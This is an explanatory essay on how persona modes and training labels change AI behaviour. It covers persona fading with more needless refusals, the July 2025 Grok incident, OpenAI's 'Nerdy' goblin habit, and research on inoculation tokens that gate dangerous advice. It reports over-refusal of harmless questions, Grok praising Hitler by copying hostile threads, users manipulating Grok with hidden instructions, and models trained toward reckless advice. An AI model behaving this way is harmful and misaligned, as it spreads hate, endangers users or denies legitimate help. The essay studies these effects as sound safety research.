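In later replies, the models moved back towards their normal way of talking, rather than just playing the character less well. The researchers searched for combinations of words that distinguished persona replies from default ones, such as "Gaston" and "fights" for the boastful hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. By the end, they found 41% fewer such patterns.

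Refusals of harmful questions increased in both kinds of conversation and approached the level of the default assistant. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma, playing Lestat, refused the question about a painful killing. Refusals of harmless questions also increased during interviews, but this took the models further from the default. Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show but refused to by the end.

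As the persona faded, the model gave fewer dangerous answers but more needless refusals, neither of which the prompt had asked for.

The researchers suggest that the persona description loses influence as the conversation grows. A related explanation comes from the Bayesian account of persona selection, in which a plain shortbread recipe would count as evidence for the Assistant, just as an insult counts as evidence for the shock comic. A persona could then fade or persist depending on how strongly it came through in the first few replies, which is consistent with Gemini starting out the rudest and remaining so. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

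Fading also matters less in practice than it might seem from these experiments. Luz de Araujo and colleagues report that their conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Most people will use a mode for a few messages, when its side effects are often near their strongest.

### The missing test of a single word

No published experiment appears to change only the mode word in a prompt, such as "unhinged". Luz de Araujo and colleagues changed a name and a long description together, and Reani and colleagues changed the whole prompt, including its sample dialogues. Fitz and colleagues replaced an entire list of adjectives to change a trait from high to low.

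Dogra and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of a name. Their comedian prompts differ only in the name, so comparing the results for Don Rickles and Mary Tyler Moore would show what a name contributes. They instead compared all the comedians together with a prompt that has no persona, which measures the combined effect of a name and an instruction to imitate that person. Even a breakdown by name would concern real people, whose jokes and interviews may appear in the training data. An adjective has no such material associated with it, though *Story Imprinting* suggests that a short description of a manner can also produce unrelated habits.

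The central claim about mode names is that a name like "unhinged" changes a model's behavior beyond what the instructions around it do. That is reasonable to expect, but nobody has published a direct measurement of how large the effect is.

### Size, models and the problem of AI judges

The requested changes in these studies were generally much larger than the unrequested ones. Sarcasm raised scores for inappropriate communication by more than half the available range, while naming a comedian raised toxicity by about 5 percentage points on average, and extreme extraversion lowered truthfulness by 5 to 9 points. The comparison is rough because the scales differ. A side effect of 5 points can still be serious in a product with millions of users, and a designer who tries out only a few replies could miss it.

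No model was consistently the most or least affected. Gemini-2.5-Flash took on the sarcastic persona most strongly and kept it longest. GPT-4.1 resisted the neuroticism prompt better than the Llama models did, but Fitz and colleagues found it the most fragile when they lowered conscientiousness. Larger models generally stayed in character longer, which could make a mode's side effects last longer too. None of the four teams tested Grok, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

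Scoring by another language model adds uncertainty. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the users' messages and then judged replies from three models, including itself. The researchers didn't show the judge the persona prompt, but they gave it three examples with human ratings, chosen partly to match the persona behind the reply, which could have indicated what to expect.

The judge's harm scores correlated well with five human raters' scores, at 0.88. Its average error was 0.8 points, several times Gemini's decline over 100 turns. Averaging over thousands of replies largely cancels random errors, but it would not remove a consistent bias against sarcasm.

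Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the judge's reliability depended heavily on the task. One of the researchers rated 50 replies for each kind of test. The judge agreed with the researcher on 98% of refusals, so the safety results are fairly solid. But they agreed only 58% of the time, little better than chance, when choosing the better of two answers to a general instruction.

Automated toxicity ratings of the same text can also differ widely. Dogra and colleagues' classifier labeled 71% of the basic jokes toxic, while their language model labeled 35% toxic. In the test with headlines, a language model rated more than 80% of the serious headlines toxic before anyone had turned them into satire. But both methods found more toxicity with comedian personas, so the direction of the change is more credible than the exact rates.

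Even the direction of a measured effect is reliable only if the judge makes the same mistakes with and without the persona. A joke in the voice of Don Rickles may sound more toxic than the same joke told plainly, and a judge influenced by the voice would report more harm when only the style had changed.

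## Grok in July 2025: which lines of the prompt caused the extremist posts

In July 2025, xAI had to work out which lines of a prompt had led Grok to praise Hitler in public. The prompt was for @grok, an account on Musk's social network X that replies when someone tags it in a post. It wasn't a mode that users could pick, but several of its lines described a character, as a mode prompt does. Some press coverage blamed one slang phrase, "maximally based".

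### From the first change to the apology

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the next few days, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt, one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and the other to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates the change to Sunday, and Fortune (2025) to Monday.

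Grok's replies had already begun to lean to the right. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be harmful, and it praised Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a worse stage, in which Grok linked Jewish studio executives to supposedly subversive themes in Hollywood films. He gives no times but places these replies before Grok's praise of Hitler.

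At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the @grok bot. The update accidentally added old, discarded instructions to the prompt. Polish users noticed first. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes Grok answering questions about Polish politics with obscene insults by Tuesday morning in Central Europe.

The best-known posts began around 8 a.m. Pacific time. An account with a stolen photo and a made-up Jewish-sounding name had celebrated the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, apparently to cause outrage. When users tagged Grok, it drew attention to the surname, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with the supposed problem. Other users got it to write violent sexual fantasies about a real person. Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character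 in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

xAI removed the published line about politically incorrect claims that day and disabled @grok at 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the update. On 12 July, it apologised for the "horrific behavior" and published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

### The three lines xAI blamed

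*Groks instructies*, a web page that reposts xAI's statement, includes all eleven of the old instructions. Several are mundane, such as replying in the post's language, leaving out links and not promising to take action for a user. xAI wrote that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the "main culprits" and named three lines.

| Instruction | Source | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
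| Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Published prompt, early July | No |
| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Published prompt, early July | No |
| Be "maximally based and truth seeking" | Old instructions | No |
| Be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media | Old instructions; similar line published in May | No |
| Tell it like it is and don't be afraid to offend politically correct people | Old instructions | Yes |
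| Understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them | Old instructions | Yes |
| Reply just like a human, be engaging and don't repeat what the post says | Old instructions | Yes |

According to xAI, the three lines sometimes made Grok set aside its core values to keep a reply engaging, which could mean giving an unethical opinion. They also made it reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. xAI blamed the instruction about tone in particular for making Grok follow earlier posts when it should have refused.

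This explains the effect of the lines about tone and replying like a human fairly well. It doesn't make clear what the line about giving offence contributed, because a bot can copy a thread or try to please a user without any view on political correctness.

The lines about tone and about replying like a human were under the heading "Formatting", next to the rule against links. Whoever wrote them probably considered them matters of presentation. In *Story Imprinting*, numbered lists and a French sentence were also enough to bring out a particular character's habits.

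xAI's changes after the incident suggest that it took the copying seriously. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes a revised prompt that extends the assumption of bias from the media to X users. The revised prompt still allows politically incorrect claims but requires empirical evidence for them. xAI evidently didn't regard that permission as the main problem, although it had removed the line on the day of the posts.

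### What "maximally based" did

The phrase "maximally based" isn't in any of the three lines xAI blamed. In online slang, "based" is praise for someone who says what they think without caring who objects, and it is especially popular on the political right. The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* blames "'maximally based' code" for the rants, and 80,000 Hours' video reads out only this one of the old instructions.

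xAI's list of the lines that caused the extremist replies includes the line about giving offence but not "maximally based". If xAI made the list by removing one line at a time and rerunning the same threads, it implies that the replies continued without "maximally based". It also implies that they stopped, or became much rarer, without the line about giving offence, even though "maximally based" was still in the prompt. "Maximally based" would then have been neither necessary nor sufficient to cause the replies.

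That would seriously undermine the claim that one slang word made Grok adopt the character, but xAI published too little to show whether it's true. It didn't say whether it removed lines one at a time or in groups, how many threads it tried or how often the extremist replies appeared. It also gave no results for the eight lines it didn't blame.

A search for main culprits can easily miss a smaller contributor. Suppose the full set of old instructions produced extremist replies in 20% of test threads, and that removing the line about giving offence cut this to 2%, while removing "maximally based" cut it to 12%. xAI could reasonably have named only the first, even though the slang phrase accounted for a sizeable share of the bad replies. (These numbers are invented.)

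Removing one line from a prompt can also fail to reveal its effect if another line has a similar meaning. Not being afraid to offend is a large part of what "based" means, so the model might have inferred much the same attitude from either line. Removing the "based" phrase would then change little, even if it had a strong effect in a prompt without the sentence about offending people.

The phrase may have affected Grok's vocabulary. Mowshowitz quotes a reply in which Grok used the words "maximum based" while explaining its preference for the name "MechaHitler". However, a user might have supplied those words, and even if they came from the prompt, they may not have caused the opinions in the reply.

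The incident is therefore weak evidence about how much a single word can change a model's behaviour. If xAI's account is right, it is better evidence that a short description of an attitude can contribute to behaviour well outside that description. Being willing to offend politically correct people doesn't require antisemitism, so the praise of Hitler was an off-target effect of that line. It is harder to say whether the praise was an off-target effect of the line about tone, because telling a model to reflect the tone of a neo-Nazi's post comes close to requesting such praise.

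### Persona, imitation or training

In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is'* (2025), the Stanford law professor Nate Persily said the bigger question was whether mass prodding by users had caused the rants or whether the instructions had been flawed all along. The prompt, the users and the model's training could all have contributed.

One explanation is that Grok inferred a persona from the prompt's line about giving offence. People who say they don't mind offending the politically correct range from comedians to neo-Nazis, and a model trained on text from all of them may give some weight to each. Engadget reports that Grok brought up Nazis in some replies without any prompting from users, which copying the user's post wouldn't explain.

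However, it is hard to tell from a screenshot whether a reply was unprompted because, as Mowshowitz points out, messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions. Grok could also read live posts on X, where its most scandalous replies were spreading fastest. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may have found those replies in searches and then made its new ones more like them, though nobody outside xAI knows whether this happened.

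Grok also didn't keep to one character. Early in the day it praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster in a follow-up. When a Jewish user asked, it said it opposed genocide. Reversals this quick look more like a bot adapting to whoever wrote last than a persona shifting as a conversation goes on.

Imitation explains the reversals better, and it also fits the name "MechaHitler", which a user introduced, according to 80,000 Hours. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok to recommend a second Holocaust. Musk gave a similar explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it.

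Language models can exaggerate what they copy, so imitation could explain even replies that were worse than the posts they answered. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote replies as simulated social media users. A classifier rated about 5% of the real users' comments toxic. Models given no examples of a user's posts wrote few toxic replies, but models given examples, especially larger models, often wrote replies more toxic than the posts they had seen.

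Persona inference and imitation are hard to separate here. Together, the three lines describe a human who isn't afraid to offend and who talks like the rest of the thread, so in a thread full of neo-Nazis, they describe a neo-Nazi. xAI could have separated the two explanations by running the old instructions on calm threads about ordinary subjects. Antisemitic replies there would point to the attitude in the prompt. If the replies appeared only in hostile threads, and continued there without the line about giving offence, imitation would be the better explanation.

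The trained model's role in the posts is the most disputed. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model" and wrote that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Mowshowitz found no reports of similar behaviour from the private version of Grok. This is good evidence that something specific to @grok set off the posts. But unlike the private version, @grok had the old instructions, the public threads and possibly a different model.

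According to a report in The Information cited by Futurism, a source who had worked closely with Grok models doubted that the underlying model had Nazi tendencies but thought the version on X lacked some basic controls that companies usually add after pre-training. 80,000 Hours also sees decent evidence that xAI had quietly introduced a new reasoning model that weekend.

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, called it credulous to blame a system prompt, since a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Mowshowitz was also confident that the published line about politically incorrect claims would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and presumed that fine-tuning was involved. Both wrote before xAI released the old instructions, so they were judging a milder text than the one @grok had received. Neither reports testing the published prompt on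 another model.

Their objection still matters, because xAI's ablations couldn't have resolved it. Removing lines from a prompt can show which lines affect the model being tested, but not whether another model would have behaved the same way. Testing that would require giving the same instructions and threads to several models.

Musk himself blamed the model on the day of the apology. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces his post, which says he spent several hours on the system prompt without success because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was trying to avoid both "MechaHitler" and answers he considered too left-wing, which is harder than preventing a repeat of the posts. But his complaint is hard to reconcile with a statement that the model had nothing to do with the posts.

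Journalists at The New York Times ran the closest thing to an independent test. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they used Grok's API, the interface for outside software, to ask 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. Answers on social issues such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

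These results confirm that xAI's prompts could change Grok's politics, and that the change was uneven. If Grok had taken on a consistent right-wing character, its answers on abortion should have shifted too. The test used isolated survey questions, so it can't show how the old instructions worked in a hostile thread.

Some writers think Grok was imitating Musk. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read blames a poorly worded prompt and new training data, but adds that Grok may have been trying to be like Musk. That week, Grok answered a question about Musk's past in the first person. Goedecke would bet that xAI had included an instruction to respond as Musk would. The old instructions contain no such line, although xAI could have used other, unpublished text.

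A combination of causes is the most plausible explanation. The timing and the unaffected private version make it likely that the old instructions triggered the worst posts, and users supplied much of the extremism that Grok copied. The attitude in the prompt probably made Grok more willing to go along with them, and its safeguards were weaker than its competitors'. The earlier replies about Hollywood suggest that the published changes, the model or both were already causing problems. There isn't enough evidence to say how much each factor contributed.

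### The missing prompt text

In May 2025, after the "white genocide" posts, xAI promised to publish its system prompts. It also promised stricter reviews, so that no single employee could change a prompt without approval, and a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. xAI's public collection of prompts explicitly covers the @grok bot, but the line about offending politically correct people had never appeared there.

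The gap misled people trying to explain the posts. On 10 July, Willison's best guess was that the two published lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims had caused the posts, which was reasonable given what he could read. Two days later, xAI blamed different lines, and he added a correction. He recommended that xAI publish every prompt automatically when it goes live, because publishing by hand was clearly inadequate.

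The old instructions entered through other code, so automatic publication might not have revealed the error unless it recorded the complete text sent to the model. xAI's usual tests also seem to have missed them. xAI said it tested the @grok prompt against the range of personas found on X before a release. After the incident, it added simulations of the threads that had set off the posts.

That month, members of Congress asked xAI whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. In their letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they also raised the possibility of a "conspiracy" version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be intentional. The prompt for Grok's conspiracist persona leaked the following month.

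### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. If a user asked for its surname, it searched the internet because it didn't have one. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and gave that as the answer, according to the explanation from xAI that Willison (2025) quotes.

Grok's name led it to search results about itself, and it took the surname from those results, so it didn't need to infer a Nazi character from its instructions. Deleting the old instructions couldn't fix this error, because the posts they had caused were now part of Grok's reputation online. Turning off web search should fix it, at least until a later model trains on news reports about the incident, but persona inference would still happen.

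Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas before replying. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango didn't trigger one.

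No line in the published prompt told Grok to look up Musk's views. Willison thought Grok searched for them because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI later gave a similar account, saying that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then tried to match the company's position by searching for what xAI or Musk had said.

Grok responded very differently when a user asked who "one" should support instead of who "you" support. It gave a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments on each side. That fits xAI's explanation, since only the "you" question is about Grok's own opinion.

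The search for Musk's opinions is closer to persona inference than the surname error is, because the model first had to work out what "Grok, built by xAI" would think, which is an inference about its own identity. It then found Musk's views through web search. A model without search might still have guessed them from its training data.

xAI's first response was a note in the prompt on 13 July. It described forming preferences from the developers' public statements as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. By 15 July, xAI had added an instruction that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

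To address the surname problem, xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching the web or X on those topics. It later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction about searching.

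## How training ties habits to a mode and spreads them to others

xAI could take the old instructions out of @grok's prompt by deleting them. Deleting a mode prompt is a less complete remedy if the developer has also trained the model under it, because training changes parameters that the model uses in every mode.

Developers may train a model this way to help it play the character better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated replies more likely. Suppose a model with a playful mode prompt writes four replies that score 7, 7, 7 and 8, and only the last one mentions a goblin. A common method compares each score with the average, 7.25, and makes the fourth reply more likely and the other three less likely. The method doesn't identify which words earned the extra point, so if goblins keep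 turning up in the funniest replies, the model learns to mention goblins.

### The goblins in "Nerdy"

Something like this happened with ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining about goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

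OpenAI investigated again and found that mentions of goblins were concentrated among users of "Nerdy". The prompt opens with a line about a nerdy mentor and includes instructions to be passionate about truth, the scientific method and critical thinking, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and to discuss weighty subjects without self-seriousness. OpenAI thinks this wording partly explains the quirkiness.

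"Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its share of the goblins was therefore 66.7 / 2.5, or about 27 times its share of the responses. All other responses made up 97.5% of the total and contained 33.3% of the mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, a "Nerdy" response contained about 78 times as many goblins as a response from elsewhere in ChatGPT.

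These figures show where goblins were mentioned, but not why. For instance, people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games, and OpenAI doesn't report adjusting for that.

Stronger evidence came from the training data, where OpenAI used Codex to compare replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't contain them. The reward designed to encourage the "Nerdy" personality tended to score replies with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the replies answered the same tasks, the difference can't be due to some tasks calling for goblins. But OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were, so it is unclear how strong the incentive was.

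PC Gamer read the changes between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from a chart that OpenAI published:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

If the "Nerdy" prompt stayed the same between these releases, changes in the model account for about 39 of every 40 mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's "Nerdy" responses. The word "nerdy" may have made mentions of fantasy creatures a little more likely from the start, but that alone can't explain a fortyfold rise.

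Outside "Nerdy", mentions of goblins increased most in the personalities that sound most like it. This resembles the affinity effect in *Story Imprinting*, where a character picked up more habits from characters similar to it. The falls in "Efficient" and "Professional" could also have a simpler explanation, since their styles leave little room for whimsical metaphors.

### From one mode to the others

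OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the "Nerdy" prompt, to see whether the habit was spreading. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI had applied the "Nerdy" reward only to replies written with the prompt.

A habit can grow by the same factor with and without a mode's prompt and still be much more common with it. In an invented example, the share of replies mentioning goblins rises from 1% to 5% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. Both rates rise fivefold, but goblins are still 50 times as common with the prompt. So a habit can spread to other modes while most users continue to see it in only one.

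The near-equal rises are harder to reconcile with the changes between releases, when the rate in "Nerdy" grew about fortyfold and the default rate less than doubled. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The chart compares finished models, which differ in much more than the "Nerdy" reward, and other training may have limited mentions of goblins in the default personality.

OpenAI describes the spread as a feedback loop with five steps:

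1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts, the replies that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

Reusing the rollouts could separate a habit from its mode. If developers fine-tune the model on replies that mention goblins and were written under the "Nerdy" prompt, but pair them with an ordinary prompt, the model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. It doesn't say how many of these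 examples began as "Nerdy" replies or whether they kept the "Nerdy" prompt.

| OpenAI's claim | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|
| "Nerdy" responses contained most of the goblins | Measured in ChatGPT traffic |
| The "Nerdy" reward favoured creature words | Measured in an audit of training datasets |
| Goblins increased both with and without the prompt | Measured during training |
| The habit transferred from "Nerdy" training to other responses | Inferred, mainly from the two rates rising together |
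| Reused replies helped to spread it | Inferred; OpenAI found creature words in the data but doesn't trace their origin |

The inferences are plausible, but another reward that happened to favour whimsical metaphors could also have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report a direct test, such as training two copies of a model, one with the "Nerdy" reward and one without.

OpenAI retired "Nerdy" in mid-March 2026. It also removed the training reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after the retirement, but the model may still have had the habit. If "Nerdy" users had moved to other personalities and seen goblins at the usual rate there, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model.

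GPT-5.5 never had a "Nerdy" personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the habit. For Codex, the company added an instruction never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without any line mentioning goblins. Anyone could use this command to measure how much the instruction suppresses the habit, but OpenAI gives no results of its own.

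### Goblins in the laboratory

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a habit of mentioning goblins stays with the prompt used in training. They fine-tuned copies of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on replies that always mentioned goblins. The replies were the same for every copy, but the system prompt before them varied. One prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's "Nerdy" prompt. Others described an angel, a secretary or "a helpful assistant".

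The researchers then tested each copy under many prompts and calculated how narrowly it had learned the habit:

narrowness = (rate under the training prompt) − (average rate under other prompts)

After training with the "Nerdy" sentence, narrowness was 61.9 percentage points, so goblins appeared mostly when the prompt included that sentence. The habit spread much further after training with "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and 39.4% with others, and Llama did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

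Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's default persona also influences its other personas. If so, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default would change every mode, while training under a more distant persona would mainly change that one. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default position before any fine-tuning. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across goblins and three other behaviours.

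They also replaced some of the trained model's activations with those of the untrained model. Where the goblin habit was narrow, replacing the activations at the system prompt greatly reduced it. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, the habit depended more on the tokens that open the Assistant's turn, which are the same in every mode.

The order of training may be one reason goblins spread in ChatGPT, even though the "Nerdy" sentence kept them in one mode here. The researchers first trained some models on goblins without a system prompt, then trained them again under one of three other prompts. The table shows average rates for the three.

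| Goblin training | With the later training prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Only with the later prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with the later prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the models that had both kinds of training, the later stage added about 22 points to the rate under prompts it hadn't used. Training under a mode prompt can thus strengthen a habit under other prompts too, if the model already has that habit by default. ChatGPT may have had a similar history, because its mentions of goblins had been increasing since GPT-5.1, although "Nerdy" training could also have caused that earlier increase.

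The first stage made the second habit less narrow even when the two stages taught different habits. When the researchers trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then taught it to praise users' answers under another prompt, the narrowness of the second habit fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. If a company trains its models in many stages, a mode's habits could therefore spread further than they did in a simple test.

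Distance from the default persona doesn't fully explain why the goblin habit stayed tied to the "Nerdy" sentence. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model to answer under that sentence as it would by default. This removed nearly all the distance between the two, but the narrowness of later goblin training fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. For cheating on coding tests, the same procedure reduced narrowness from 18.5 points to about zero.

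The laboratory experiment differs from OpenAI's case mainly in its training method. The laboratory models learned by copying examples that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's model wrote its own replies and received a reward that only tended to favour goblins.

### An invented word for unsafe behaviour

The word "nerdy" already had associations before OpenAI trained a model to act nerdy. It is easier to find out how much influence training can give a label if it starts with no meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token, the quarantine token, to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to associate it with unsafe behaviour.

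They wanted to keep that behaviour out of ordinary use. They built on inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe as changing training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. For example, a developer might add an instruction to cheat on coding tests to training examples that contain cheating. The model is then less likely to cheat when nobody asks it to than if it had been trained without the instruction.

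O'Brien and colleagues started with a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had not yet been post-trained. They trained it on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pre-training text. In the documents, AI systems behave badly when the quarantine token is present and well when it is absent. They kept the ordinary word "quarantine" out of the documents and set up the training so that the model learned to read the token but not to write it.

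They next trained the model on 200,000 normal conversations to make it a chat assistant. Finally, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous advice on money, medicine and extreme sports. Each of these conversations had a system prompt that contained the token and used one of 64 wordings.

Without the token, the model gave harmful answers to new questions on these subjects 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the special documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. When the researchers put the token back in the system prompt, misbehaviour rose sharply, to about the comparison model's level under the same prompt.

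The token also changed the model's answers on a multiple-choice personality test. The model scored low on all three "Dark Triad" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) without the token, but near the top of the scale with it. Its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness hardly changed.

The fine-tuning had taught the model only to give dangerous advice, so these shifts look like persona generalisation. The synthetic documents could also have contributed, because some described deceptive or sadistic AI systems. The researchers trained other models on documents in which the token only made an AI steer every conversation towards baking or the Golden Gate Bridge. After the same fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the token made these models misbehave about as much as the others. This suggests that the token's effect came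 mostly from the fine-tuning rather than the documents. But the researchers gave the personality test only to a model trained on documents about unsafe behaviour, so it is unclear whether the baking model would also have scored high for psychopathy.

When the token was absent, the unsafe documents reduced dangerous advice by an average of 31.5 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for the harmless documents.

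### Similar words can bring the behaviour back

The behavior tied to the quarantine token also appeared without it. The researchers tested the system prompt "You are an AI assistant" on its own, then with the name of a mode added in ordinary English.

| Mode named in the prompt | Dangerous advice | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
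| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, the rates were 0% and 2% for all four prompts, so the three mode names were harmless until the researchers trained the model with a different label. A product could have the same problem if a developer trained one mode to be insulting and later added a mode with a similar name, even if the new mode's instructions were polite.

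The sentence around the name may also have had an effect, because many of the training prompts had a similar form. All three words suggest a test environment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their meaning from the effect of the sentence's form. Testing an unrelated name, such as "gardening mode", would have helped to separate them.

The behaviour could also become attached to an unintended label. In a reinforcement learning experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded a model for giving dangerous advice and following formatting rules in the same reply. Afterwards, adding formatting rules to a question increased misbehaviour even without the token.

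Labels in plain English have a similar weakness. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Daniel Tan and colleagues, which shares its main title with the paper by Wichers and colleagues, reports that the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in models inoculated against it. The prompt had not appeared in training and called only for insecure code.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, confined the trained habit more tightly by giving a new token its meaning before they fine-tuned the model. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the token, not the model's own parameters, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful examples with the token as the entire system prompt, and removed the token before testing.

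In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. When the training label was an English sentence, typing that sentence made 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When the label was the token instead, typing the same sentence made only 0.1% of them misaligned.

Africa and Holmes also tried a token that began as a copy of the word "thing" and skipped the step that gave it meaning. Typing text that looked like this token could bring the reckless advice back. With the meaningful token, which users couldn't type, none of 21 typed prompts on sports or finance made the answers noticeably more dangerous than the original model's. The reckless habit was still present, though, and on two of the three models an attacker with access to the parameters could find strings that recovered some of it. The method also failed for flattery and harassment.

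### Which differences might matter

Both the goblins and the dangerous advice remained more common with their labels than without them. Goblins were 78 times as common in "Nerdy", while the quarantine token could at most have raised dangerous advice from 21% of answers to 100%, or about fivefold. The ratio is higher for goblins mainly because ChatGPT rarely mentions them elsewhere. The spread of dangerous advice to a fifth of answers without the token is far more serious than an occasional mention of goblins.

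The kind of habit may affect how far it spreads. O'Brien and colleagues also made versions of the dangerous advice in German, in capitals, in verse and in imitation Shakespeare. The models learned the style and the dangerous advice from the same conversations, with the same token. Without the token, they used the style almost as often but gave dangerous advice much less often. The goblin habit is also a matter of style, so it isn't surprising that it spread to other modes.

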